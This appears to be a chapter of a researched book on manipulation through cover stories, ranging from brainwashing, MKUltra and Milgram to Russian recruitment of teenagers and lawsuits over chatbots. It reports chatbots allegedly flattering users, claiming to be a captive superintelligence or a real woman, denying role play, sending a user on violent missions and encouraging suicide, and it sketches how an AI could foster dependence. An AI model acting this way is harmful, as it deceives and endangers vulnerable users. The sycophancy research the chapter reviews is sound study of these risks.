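In a stricter test in 1991, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues gave people subliminal self-help tapes that supposedly contained hidden messages to improve either memory or self-esteem, and secretly switched half the labels. After a month, the hidden messages had none of the promised effects, but more than a third of the listeners believed they had improved in whatever the label promised.

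Psychologists have also had trouble repeating the results of some well-known experiments in which people saw words without noticing what linked them. In the 1990s, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age reportedly walked more slowly afterwards. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues in Brussels repeated the experiment in 2012, timing the walk with infrared sensors, and found no effect. They then led some experimenters to expect slow walking, and the students those experimenters tested did walk more slowly. As in Sydney, the experimenter's expectations seem to have mattered more than the supposed cause.

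An ordinary chatbot could not send subliminal messages even if they worked better, because its words stay on the screen for as long as the user likes. A system that generates video or controls an app's display could flash a message too briefly to notice, and one that generates speech could hide a faint sentence under music. But there is little reason to do either, because the biased writing assistants and shopping chatbots changed what people wrote or chose with text that anyone could read.

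### Brainwashing in Korea

The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950 to describe Chinese methods of political re-education. It seemed to fit what happened to American prisoners in the Korean War. Captured airmen confessed to dropping germ bombs, and when the fighting ended in 1953, 21 Americans chose to stay with their captors. Many people at home concluded that the communists had discovered a scientific way to control minds.

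Researchers who studied the returning prisoners found no evidence of such a discovery. Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, two doctors who investigated communist interrogation for the CIA, described methods that police forces had used for generations. Interrogators kept a prisoner alone, cold, hungry and short of sleep, and questioned him day after day. In time, the interrogator became the only person who could talk to him or improve his situation. Some interrogators seemed to sincerely want to help him.

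In the larger camps, the Chinese separated officers from their men, recruited informers, and delivered letters containing bad news from home while withholding others. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed prisoners on their release, argued that this broke up the friendships in which soldiers would normally have checked what they heard and encouraged one another to resist. He later called the process coercive persuasion. Captors also asked for small concessions, such as copying out a mildly critical remark about America, and then asked for larger ones. A man who had signed one statement found it harder to explain why he would not sign the next.

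This explains why isolation and dependence mattered more than any special technique. A lecture on the evils of capitalism that people could easily laugh at among friends is much harder to dismiss when they have had no other source of news for months and the lecturer also decides who gets medicine.

Even so, the effect on beliefs was limited. More than 4,000 American prisoners went home, about 200 for each one who stayed, and the airmen withdrew their confessions once they were free. Their captors had used extreme pressure to coerce them into making false statements, and the prisoners knew who was applying it.

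Laboratory studies of isolation are less informative than they look, because they have demand characteristics of their own. Orne and a colleague left people alone for four hours in a pleasant, well-lit room with iced water and a sandwich. One group signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button, while the other was told it was only a comparison group. On 13 of 14 measures, the first group showed more of the symptoms that researchers usually attribute to sensory deprivation. This doesn't show that solitary confinement is harmless, since prisoners have no panic button and can't leave after four hours.

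### MKUltra

The CIA started its own programme, MKUltra, in 1953, partly because it feared falling behind. Over the following two decades it paid for research on drugs, hypnosis, electric shocks and isolation, some of it on people who had not consented. CIA officers gave LSD to unsuspecting people, including Frank Olson, an army scientist who fell to his death from a hotel window days later.

The agency often hid its role behind private foundations. One of these, the Human Ecology Fund, helped pay for Orne and Evans's experiment in Sydney. Under an earlier name, it also supported research that Orne and Hinkle used in their chapters of *The Manipulation of Human Behavior* (Biderman and Zimmer, 1961), a collection on interrogation with separate chapters on isolation, drugs and hypnosis. The research it funded did not produce encouraging results. Deshere's article was equally discouraging about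 using hypnosis to extract secrets, but it matches Orne's work almost word for word in places, so it can't count as an independent opinion.

The CIA had already tried hypnosis. According to John Marks, whose request for documents uncovered the surviving MKUltra files, an officer named Morse Allen hypnotized a secretary in 1954 and told her to shoot a colleague. She picked up an unloaded pistol and pulled the trigger. Allen doubted that this proved anything, because she was a cooperative volunteer in a government office, following the orders of someone she trusted. Orne later made the same objection to the experiments with snakes and acid.

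The psychiatrist Ewen Cameron, working in Montreal with CIA money, tried to erase his patients' habits of thought with drugs and repeated electric shocks, and to install new ones by playing them recorded messages for days. Many lost large parts of their memory, but the treatment did not make patients obedient.

The CIA's director had most of the MKUltra files destroyed in 1973. The surviving files, mainly financial papers, contain no sign of a dependable method of controlling people. Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran the programme, wrote towards the end of his career that its drugs and techniques affected individuals too unpredictably to be useful in operations. The destroyed files could have contained evidence of a method that worked, but it would be odd for an agency to abandon one.

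An AI system that communicates by text, voice or images can't lock people up, drug them or withhold their food. It can threaten, and it can repeat a message more persistently than Cameron's tape recorders, but the listener can turn it off. It could most plausibly imitate coercive persuasion by making a person dependent on it. A chatbot is available at any hour, and it could encourage a lonely person to distrust friends and family until it was the main voice they heard. That would require the person's cooperation over weeks or months, and relatives might well notice. The engineer had a team around her and went home every evening, so her false colleague had far less control over her than an interrogator has over a prisoner.

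## Doing real harm in the belief that it is a game, a test or a simulation

Orne doubted that any laboratory could show whether hypnosis makes people do terrible things, because people in a laboratory assume that the experimenter won't let anyone get hurt. In a footnote to his 1972 article, he added that a criminal could exploit the same assumption by pretending to run an experiment, and so get people to harm themselves or others. He had no doubt that this was possible, but he saw no special power over the mind in it and called it trickery, no different from any other misrepresentation.

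Trickery can nevertheless do what people feared hypnosis could do. Orne traces that fear to the idea that a hypnotist could make a repugnant act seem acceptable by changing what a person perceives or remembers. He replies that hypnotized people never quite lose touch with the real world, since they walk around a chair even when the hypnotist has suggested that it isn't there. An ordinary lie can work without changing what a person perceives. The pump engineer could see and hear perfectly well, but nothing on her screen contradicted the story about a security drill.

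### How a cover story works

A cover story can succeed where a bribe would fail because it changes what a person thinks she is doing without changing her values. A thief who offered the engineer money would have had to overcome her loyalty to the company, but she went along with the supposed drill out of that same loyalty.

People can more easily believe that a situation is only a game or a test because many such stories are true. Companies send their own staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, shops hire people to pose as customers, and television crews play pranks on strangers. Most people have come across a harmless deception of this kind and know that the organisers keep it secret.

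A handler can then divide the job into tasks that each look harmless. The engineer's false colleague might have hidden the theft this way, asking her to put a public brochure in the outside folder first, then an outdated drawing, and only later the new designs. Each time nothing bad happened, she would have had a little more reason to trust the next request.

The story also accounts for things that would otherwise worry her, such as the request to tell nobody. In an invented example, the engineer starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that an unusual request is part of a theft. Honest colleagues ask for secrecy in 1 such request out of 100, and thieves in 80 out of 100. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the request for secrecy should raise her estimate to

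(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.45

or 45 per cent, which is easily enough to make her pick up the phone. But someone running a security exercise would want secrecy too, perhaps as often as a thief would. If she is only choosing between an exercise and a theft, the request fits both equally well and her estimate stays at 1 per cent. The same goes for the unfamiliar folder and the colleague she has never met.

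### Whether Milgram's participants believed in the shocks

In his obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram led participants to believe they were helping with a study of how punishment affects learning. Each participant drew lots with an actor posing as another volunteer, and Milgram had fixed the draw so that the participant always became the "teacher". The actor, as the "learner", sat strapped into a chair with electrodes on him. After each wrong answer, the teacher had to give him a stronger shock, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. The learner complained, screamed, begged for it to stop and eventually went silent, while the experimenter told the teacher to carry on.

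In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, 65 per cent of the 40 participants continued to 450 volts. The forty psychiatrists Milgram asked had predicted that about one person in a thousand would do so.

The usual conclusion is that ordinary people will hurt a stranger if an authority tells them to. That follows only if the teachers thought they were hurting him. If they saw through the cover story, the experiment shows only that people will press a switch they think is harmless.

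Gina Perry, a historian of science, found in Milgram's archives an unpublished analysis by his assistant, Taketo Murata, of whether people's belief in the shocks affected how strong a shock they gave. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 18 of the 23 variations, people who fully believed the shocks were real gave weaker ones on average than people who did not. If believers were equally likely to average weaker or stronger shocks in each variation, they would average weaker shocks in 18 or more variations about once in 200 tries.

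*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that 56 per cent of the 656 participants who filled in questionnaires afterwards refused at some point to continue. Perry says that those who believed the learner was really being harmed were two and a half times more likely to refuse. The 56 per cent figure is compatible with 65 per cent obedience in the best-known version of the experiment, because people obeyed much less in some of the other versions. In an earlier analysis of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions, most of those who had obeyed said they carried on because they did not think the learner was really being harmed.

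These answers have a weakness, because Milgram asked participants what they had believed only after telling them the truth. Someone who has just given a screaming man what seemed to be the maximum shock has good reason to remember doubting that it was real.

The psychologist Laura Niemi and the philosophers Edouard Machery and John Doris reject the idea that Milgram's participants obeyed because they thought the shocks were fake. They write in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and that those who obeyed and those who refused reported very similar levels of belief. They have also identified 20 replications from around the world. In one, people followed orders to torment job applicants with negative comments until the applicants failed a qualifying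 exam.

Both sides use Milgram's own data, so their disagreement may stem from how they separate believers from doubters. Perry and colleagues compare participants who fully believed the shocks were real with everyone else, including those who had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real. On the evidence so far, doubt probably made it easier for some participants to obey without explaining most of the obedience.

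A manipulator could exploit what Milgram's experiment showed whether or not the teachers believed the shocks were real. If they did, then many people will knowingly do harm for someone in a lab coat. If they didn't, then many people will do things they would otherwise refuse to do once they have decided that none of it is real. The teachers who doubted the shocks were right, but the same reasoning would have led them to electrocute a man if the shocks had been real.

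### Giving shocks to a woman who did not exist

Niemi and colleagues also argue that the participants on film are too visibly distressed to have known the shocks were fake. But in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) found that people can be this upset by shocks they know to be fake.

Researchers at University College London rebuilt the experiment in virtual reality. The 34 participants wore 3D glasses and sat at a desk with a shock machine, surrounded by large projection screens. The learner was an obviously computer-generated woman, and the researchers told participants that she was virtual. Twenty-three people saw and heard her throughout. She winced, said she had never agreed to this, shouted for the experiment to stop, and slumped forward near the end. The other 11 saw her for only a few seconds at the start and then read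 her answers as text, which included no protests.

| | Saw and heard her (23 people) | Text only (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
| Said they had wanted to stop | 12 | 1 |
| Typical wait before the next shock when she first sat silent near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

People who could see her sweated more around each shock, and their average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 by the end. When she stopped answering, eight of them repeated the question, and one called "Hello? Hello?" before turning to the experimenter in apparent concern. Two later admitted that they had emphasized the correct answers to help her. Five of the 12 who wanted to stop knew Milgram's work well. This might have influenced them, although knowing it made no detectable difference across the whole group.

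Slater and colleagues distinguish between participants' explicit knowledge that no one was being hurt and their implicit sense that they were causing distress. Participants reacted emotionally as if the distress were real, but most acted on their knowledge that it was not, and 17 of the 23 gave every shock. Some said they could continue only by repeatedly reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening.

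This is roughly what a cover story offers a person who starts to feel uneasy, since it gives her a reason to ignore discomfort that could be a useful warning. The results also suggest that the warning depends on seeing or hearing someone suffer, but the text-only learner was out of sight and did not complain, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of sight and sound. The engineer had neither cue, because copying a file causes no visible or audible suffering. The company would notice its loss only when a rival released a suspiciously similar pump.

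The study was small, and the researchers were not trying to measure obedience. The experimenter reminded people who hesitated that they could stop whenever they wanted. No one was in danger in Milgram's laboratory or in this one. If the people involved are telling the truth, the reverse has happened outside the laboratory, where they thought nothing was at stake but someone was in danger.

### The prank at Kuala Lumpur airport

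On 13 February 2017, two women rubbed the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, in the departure hall of Kuala Lumpur's airport. He died on the way to hospital.

The women were Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank show. North Korean men posing as producers from other Asian countries had recruited them separately. In the weeks before the killing, the men had paid them to play similar pranks, rubbing harmless oil or lotion on strangers in places such as shopping centres and airports.

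If this account is true, it is a very clear case of the mechanism. The handlers did not need to lead the women gradually to a worse act, because they did what they had done several times before, only with a different liquid. The women had no reason to want Kim dead, and may not have known who he was.

Malaysian police did not believe the women. The police chief said they had known the liquid was toxic, because they had been careful with their hands and had gone straight to wash them. In August 2018, the judge ordered the women to present a defence, having found enough evidence of a "well-planned conspiracy" between them and four North Koreans. He also cited their hurry to reach the toilets. The four men had left Malaysia on the day of the killing, and North Korea denied any involvement.

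The hand-washing is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone with oil on her hands would wash them as quickly as someone with nerve agent on them, particularly if the producer had told her to. Huong's return to the same airport two days later, where police arrested her, fits her story better than the prosecution's.

No court decided whether the women knew. In March 2019, after lobbying by Indonesia's government, prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against Aisyah without explanation, and she went home without being acquitted. Huong pleaded guilty the next month to a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means. She was sentenced to three years and four months, but was freed in May because the sentence ran from her arrest and she got time off. Murder carried a mandatory death sentence when the women were charged, so an innocent person would also have had good reason to plead guilty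 to the lesser charge.

### Quest games in Kharkiv

In December 2024, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that it had caught two groups of 15- and 16-year-olds photographing air defences near Kharkiv. According to the SBU's *SSU and National Police detain minors in Kharkiv who spied for FSB*, the FSB, Russia's security service, had recruited them under the guise of a "quest game". The players received coordinates, went to the place, took photos and videos, and wrote a short description. The two groups, which operated separately, sent this material to a handler in an anonymous chat, and Russia used it for air strikes on the city. The SBU said it had also uncovered an assignment to burn transformers serving the railway that carries Ukrainian troops to the front.

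*The teens drawn to acts of mayhem*, a Financial Times investigation (Warrell and Miller, 2026), describes these teenagers as unwitting. According to the SBU, Ukraine's security service, two of them believed they were competing for a cash prize (The Irish Times, 2025). All of this comes from the SBU, which has an interest in presenting Russia as a country that tricks children into spying.

Believing it was a game is more plausible for some of the tasks than for others. Scavenger hunts often involve finding a place and photographing it. But a teenager in a city under regular bombardment can probably guess what photographs of its air defences are for, and no ordinary game involves burning transformers. The SBU itself treated one member as an organiser and accused him of sabotage, which carries a possible life sentence. He may have known much more than the friends he sent out with their phones.

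In *What's behind the rise of teens spying for Russia?* (2026), a designer of location-based games doubts whether the teenagers really thought they were playing, and suggests the game may have been an excuse. He points out that it consisted of messages and pictures on an ordinary chat service, with no specially built app, and that most other known cases involve no game. Normunds Mežviets, who heads Latvia's security service, told Warrell and Miller that anyone who is not "a total blockhead" will sooner or later understand what they are doing.

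A recruit who realises "sooner or later" that the task isn't a game can do a good deal of harm before then. If the handler needs only one set of photographs, the story doesn't have to last until the recruit is asked to commit arson.

A game can also hide its purpose better if the useful information is a by-product of play. In 2022, the SBU, Ukraine's security service, described a phone game in which players looked for "boxes" of virtual prizes exchangeable for electronic money, according to *СБУ*, a Ukrainian news report by Курс України. The SBU said that players photographed their surroundings along the route, including military sites, and that a technology firm controlled by Russian intelligence could access the app. It said it had detained two teenagers who had been photographing checkpoints, grain elevators and roads. If the claim is accurate, a child could play the game as intended without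 receiving a suspicious order.

More recently, Ukraine's police have warned of geolocation games in which a child photographs infrastructure or military equipment to reach the next level. LB.ua's *Спецслужби Росії вербують дітей через онлайн-ігри* (2026) reports that the warning also covers "tests of courage", such as spraying graffiti or leaving a parcel somewhere.

### Deceived, paid or threatened

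The quest games are only a small part of a larger recruitment campaign, and most recruits seem to know they are breaking the law. An SBU spokesman quoted in *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation* (Perepechko) said that most of the people detained had acted knowingly, but some had been deceived. About 175 of the roughly 700 were under 18.

By late 2026 the number of minors recruited had doubled. The SBU told the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) that Russian intelligence had recruited 365 minors for sabotage and terrorism since 2024, or 26.4 per cent of all recruits. Факты ICTV's *Поджоги, взрывчатка и диверсии* (2026) gives much lower figures from prosecutors, who had brought 38 cases against 45 minors since Russia's full-scale invasion. Courts had convicted 23 of them, and the other 22 were still on trial. The two offices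 may be counting different things. Neither figure shows how many minors thought they were playing a game, and the methods officials listed were mainly blackmail, threats, promises of quick money, and attention for teenagers who wanted company or recognition.

Money and threats often come one after the other. БНТ Новини's *Опасни мисии за джобни пари*, a Bulgarian report, describes a boy in Kharkiv who received 8 euros for putting up posters and then 20 euros for spraying graffiti. When the handler ordered him to burn a transformer box, he refused. The handler then sent him his father's phone number and said something would happen to his father if he did not do it. The boy lit the fire, then put it out because he realised it could cause a train crash. This was coercion, because he understood what he was doing and acted because of the threat, although harmless-looking tasks had led him into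 it.

The people involved may describe the same act differently. In December 2024, two 15-year-olds set off bombs near police stations in Kharkiv. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU and National Police detain underage enemy agents who detonated explosives* reports that they were recruited because they were looking for "easy" money on Telegram. In *Russia Recruits Ukrainian Children for Sabotage*, the boy says that he didn't want to do it but his recruiters persuaded him, and that he was afraid they would detonate the bomb in his hands. Both accounts could be true, since someone looking for easy money can become too frightened to stop.

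One case near Kyiv combined a threat with a cover story. UA.News' *Russia recruited teenagers to carry out sabotage operations in the Kyiv region* describes how two boys met what they thought were girls on Telegram. The girls stopped replying, and a man claiming to be an SBU officer told each boy that his new friend was under arrest for treason and that he might face charges himself. He could avoid them by "helping the investigation". The 17-year-old set fire to several trucks belonging to a logistics company, while the handler was preparing the 16-year-old to scatter screws on a road. The older boy must have known he was burning trucks, but he may have believed he was doing it for his own country's security service. The engineer also thought she was helping the people whose job was to protect her employer.

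Other cover stories conceal less. According to Mežviets, handlers tell recruits that a certain man owes someone money and offer 500 euros to burn his car as punishment. A teenager who accepts is wrong about whom he is working for and why, but he knows he is committing arson. He therefore knows enough to refuse, unlike a child hunting for virtual boxes.

Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia has detained at least 240 minors in terrorism and sabotage cases* (2026), Russian authorities blame Ukrainian intelligence for recruiting the minors they have detained since the start of the full-scale war, and police say at least 205 of them had agreed to commit arson for money. The Russian news outlet Mediazona reports that these teenagers typically did not know their targets were connected to the war. Recruiters told them the fires were part of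 an insurance fraud or a feud between businesses. Some footage of the arsons appeared on Ukrainian military intelligence's social media accounts. But the human rights group Memorial says Russian security forces have often brought terrorism charges without enough evidence, partly to get around age limits.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that both countries deny running such operations and that nobody could independently verify either side's numbers. It describes Ukraine as more open about its investigations and says Russian authorities rarely provide evidence and often rely on confessions filmed by the FSB, which is known for coercing people.

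Human handlers ran all of these operations. In Malaysia they met the women in person. In Ukraine they worked mostly through chat apps and adapted to each target, talking about games with one teenager and flirting with another. A language model could write such messages, but these cases do not show whether it could also choose the right targets, keep a story consistent for weeks and switch to threats at the right time. They do show that some people will commit serious crimes for a stranger they know only through text. They do not show how often an approach fails, because the authorities' count of hundreds of recruits leaves out everyone who ignored the first message.

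### What to do when it might be real

Someone who receives a strange request often cannot find out immediately whether it is a test. She can still ask what would follow if she were wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the situation is real, *H* the harm that the act would then do, and *B* the benefit of going along. The expected harm is *p* × *H*, and she should comply only if

*B* > *p* × *H*

Suppose the engineer is 99 per cent sure that the drill is genuine, so *p* is 1 per cent. The designs are worth 5 million euros to the company, and her help in testing the alarm is worth 1,000. The expected harm is then 50,000 euros, fifty times the benefit, so she should refuse even though the drill is almost certainly genuine. Copying the files would be justified only if *p* were below 1,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or one in 5,000.

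She could also phone the security office, using a number she already has. The false colleague might object that a call would ruin the exercise, but a ruined exercise would cost the company only the 1,000 euros it would have gained, far less than the 50,000 euros of expected harm from copying the files without checking.

A cautious person can still agree to most requests, because they would do little harm even if the story behind them were false. Almost any request could conceivably be part of a plot, but the rule only gets in the way when *H* is large, as it is with confidential designs, fires or explosives. The rule can also recommend going along with an alarm. If a colleague says that the fire alarm is only a drill, the rule recommends leaving anyway, because staying would save only ten minutes of work and could be fatal if the colleague is wrong.

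The rule would probably not have saved Kim Jong-nam, assuming the women were telling the truth. Someone who has rubbed oil on strangers for a camera many times, without hurting anyone, might reasonably put the chance that today's liquid is a nerve agent at one in a million. Even if she values a life at 10 million euros, the expected harm is 10 euros, less than she might be paid for the prank. The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of *p*, and a handler can keep that estimate low by making the early tasks harmless.

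The rule fails for anyone whom the cover story has completely convinced that she is in a simulation. For her, *p* is zero, so *p* × *H* is zero however terrible the act would be if it were real, and the rule permits anything with the slightest benefit.

One solution is to base *p* on how often people who feel this certain are wrong, instead of on how certain she feels. If one in every 1,000 employees who are sure they are in a drill is mistaken, *p* is 0.1 per cent, the expected harm from copying the designs is 5,000 euros, and she should still refuse. The people who missed the swapped photographs were overconfident, which is good reason not to trust one's own certainty here.

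If she thinks the whole world is a simulation, and not just today's task, she also has to say what she means by "real", because she would be part of the simulation herself and can still be hurt. The same might be true of the people around her. So *p* should measure the chance that the act will harm someone, and believing that the world is simulated does not reduce that chance to zero. The virtual woman in London was different, because the researchers had programmed her and had an actor record her lines, and the participants knew this.

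These repairs help only if she is still willing to consider that she might be mistaken, because a person with no doubt will not estimate *p*. To be protected in that case, she would need to have decided beforehand not to do certain things, such as setting fire to a truck, even as a game.

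## People who acted on a chatbot's story

Human handlers invented the prank show in Kuala Lumpur and the quest games in Kharkiv. In several other cases, the false story came at least partly from a chatbot, and nobody seems to have planned what followed. Most of these chatbot users believed a fiction was real, unlike the women in Kuala Lumpur, who said they had thought a real attack was a game.

### Gavalas v. Google

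On 4 March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida. No court has tested the family's allegations. According to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, the complaint does not include full transcripts of Jonathan's conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot.

Jonathan Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for help with shopping, travel and video games. On 12 August he tried its voice mode, and that night he told Gemini it was creepy and "way too real". The next day, Google introduced a feature that let Gemini remember past conversations. He soon upgraded to a subscription costing $250 a month, which gave him Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's most capable model at the time.

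The family says that the chatbot then took on a persona he hadn't asked for. It called him its husband, claimed to be a conscious superintelligence in "digital captivity", and said he had been chosen to free it. It also told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was working for a foreign intelligence service. When he sent it a photograph of a nearby car's licence plate, it pretended to look up the number and replied that the people in the car had followed him home.

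In late September, it began sending him on "missions". The first took him to a storage facility near Miami International Airport, more than 90 minutes' drive away, where a truck was supposedly bringing a humanoid robot for the chatbot to use as a body. It told him to intercept the truck and cause a "catastrophic accident" that would leave no witnesses. He arrived with knives and tactical gear, but there was no truck. On 1 October he went back for a medical mannequin supposedly in one of the storage rooms, and failed again. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit alleges Google chatbot was behind a user's delusions and death* reports that another mission targeted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

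At one point Gavalas asked Gemini whether they were in a role-playing experience so realistic that the player wonders whether it is a game. According to The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*, the complaint quotes Gemini as calling this a "classic dissociation response" and answering: "Is this a 'role playing experience'? No."

The family alleges that after the missions failed, Gemini encouraged him to kill himself so that they could be together, and continued to do so when he wrote that he was frightened. He died on 2 October 2025.

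Google told reporters that the conversations were fantasy role play. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google says that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, though AI models are not perfect. Google also says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. But the family claims in its complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, that "no self-harm detection was triggered". The family also says that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it.

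In May 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the family's claims are really about what the chatbot wrote and that courts have refused to apply product liability law to ideas (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). The family replied in June that Gemini's output is not speech and that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect a dangerous design (MLex, *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue*, 2026). The judge had not ruled on Google's request when Beck reviewed the case in *The Rabbit Hole* for the newsletter Court Watch.

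Google's defence and the family's account are more compatible than they first appear. Telling Gavalas that Gemini was an AI would not have contradicted the story, since he believed he was in love with an AI. The hotline referrals should have done more to make him doubt it, but he could persuade Gemini to continue. Beck reports that, according to Google's motion, Gemini once tried to end the conversation over concerns for his safety, and Gavalas told it that it had misunderstood him.

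His question about role play was sensible, but he asked the chatbot, the only party that could not give him an independent answer. The engineer would have made the same mistake by asking her false colleague whether the drill was real.

The missing truck should also have been strong evidence against the story. When Gavalas reported that the loading bay was empty, Gemini allegedly called off the mission and told him that the Department of Homeland Security had detected him. A conspiracy powerful enough to stop the truck would explain its absence just as well as the truck never having existed, so Gavalas kept believing the story.

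It is unclear how much of the story he supplied himself. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* reports that his father found about 2,000 pages of chat logs and that the Wall Street Journal has seen transcripts. If the case goes to trial, the logs could show who first mentioned the robot and how often Gemini stepped out of the story.

### A simulated world, a suspicious receipt and a crossbow

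In June 2025, Kashmir Hill's New York Times article *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* described Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan who had been using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May, he asked it about the theory that people live in a computer simulation. After some discussion, he came to believe ChatGPT when it told him that the world had been built to contain him, and that he was one of a few souls placed in false systems to wake them up.

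When he asked how to escape, ChatGPT reportedly advised him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anxiety medication, take more ketamine and see other people as little as possible, and he did. It also told him that he could fly if he fully believed he could, but he did not try.

Torres eventually accused ChatGPT of lying. It confessed, claimed to have done the same to twelve other people, and encouraged him to expose it to journalists. The confession may not be evidence of a plan, since a model that agrees with its user can be expected to agree with an accusation too. Torres came to believe he was dealing with a conscious machine whose morality he had to protect from its makers, and he did not return to his old view of the world.

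Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, already suspected a conspiracy against him. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT supported his belief that his mother was behind it and interpreted receipts as containing coded messages. In August 2025 he killed his mother and then himself. The Wall Street Journal found that he had a history of mental instability and had turned on ChatGPT's memory, which let the same story continue across conversations.

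On Christmas Day 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told police he had come to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot girlfriend he had created on the companion app Replika. When he told the chatbot he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it later called his plan wise. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. The judge found that Chail had become psychotic (lost touch with reality), but that he was already thinking about killing before then. He had earlier tried to join the armed forces to get near the royal family, so Replika seems to have encouraged a plan he already had.

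Sometimes the false belief is simply that the chatbot is a person. Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired man in New Jersey with cognitive impairments, chatted on Facebook Messenger with a flirtatious Meta chatbot that repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address. He set out to visit, fell on the way and died three days later.

### How a conversation turns into a delusion

None of this requires a chatbot to have a plan. A language model writes each reply to fit the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies.

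The user usually offers an idea first, perhaps only as a question. A sycophantic model calls it profound and adds a detail, such as a name for people who have supposedly woken up from a simulation. The user then asks about that detail. The conversation now contains two messages that treat the detail as real, and the most natural continuation is a third. After a few hundred messages, neither the user nor the model may be able to identify where the idea came from.

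Nothing in a chat marks the end of a story the way putting away the dice marks the end of a game. A user can ask about a spreadsheet and then continue the story in the same window. A model trained to stay in character may treat a request for help as part of the plot, as the Gavalas family says Gemini did.

Memory, when switched on, then carries the story from one conversation into the next. Without it, a person who opened a new chat would have to explain the mission from the start, which would be a small test of how the story sounds to an outsider.

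A user's doubts don't stop the process if the model responds to them as part of the story, whereas a friend might laugh or call a relative. Gavalas's chatbot allegedly diagnosed him with dissociation when he asked about role play, and Torres's chatbot responded to his doubts with a confession.

Developers did not intend this result, but they have reasons to build the features that contribute to it. Users like agreement, staying in character makes for better fiction, and memory saves people from repeating themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because it had made the model too agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback such as users' thumbs-up ratings. Training on the same kind of signal led the small model in the experiments by Williams and colleagues to encourage drug use.

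### Measuring the loop

Researchers can't ethically try to make healthy volunteers delusional, so they have studied the loop in pieces.

In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues tested how models respond to a user who is becoming deluded. They wrote 16 conversations in which the user's delusion grows over 12 messages, such as the belief that he is a chosen messenger or that an AI loves him. They sent the user's messages to eight models, and another model scored the replies from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for building on it. The average score was 0.91. The models suggested getting help in only about a third of the replies where it would have been appropriate, and they did worse when the user only hinted at a dangerous plan. But the user's messages were fixed in advance, so the simulated user became more deluded however well the model replied.

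In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how sycophantic models affect people in ordinary quarrels. The eleven models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted that model more and were more eager to use it again. Overconfidence after a quarrel is far milder than belief in a captive superintelligence, but the loop depends on the same reaction at every step.

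Memory may also affect how readily a model agrees with its user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without that background. Models given the background generally agreed with people more. A stored profile of the user had the largest effect, especially in Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Gavalas used.

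*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that sycophantic chatbots can mislead even careful reasoners. It simulates conversations between a chatbot and a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. The more sycophantic the chatbot was, the more often the simulated user became confident of something false. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still select which facts to mention.

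An invented example shows how. A man thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his neighbours are spying on him, which is odds of 1 to 9. He asks a chatbot about it every evening, and each time it picks out one true fact from what he has told it, such as a car parked outside with its lights on. Suppose he would be twice as likely to come across each fact if the neighbours were spies. By Bayes' rule, each one doubles his odds:

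1/9 × 2ⁿ

After three facts the odds are 8 to 9, a probability of 47 per cent. After six they are 64 to 9, and he is 88 per cent sure. His arithmetic is right, but he wrongly assumes that the chatbot reports whatever it finds. It leaves out the many evenings when nothing happened, each of which should have lowered his estimate a little.

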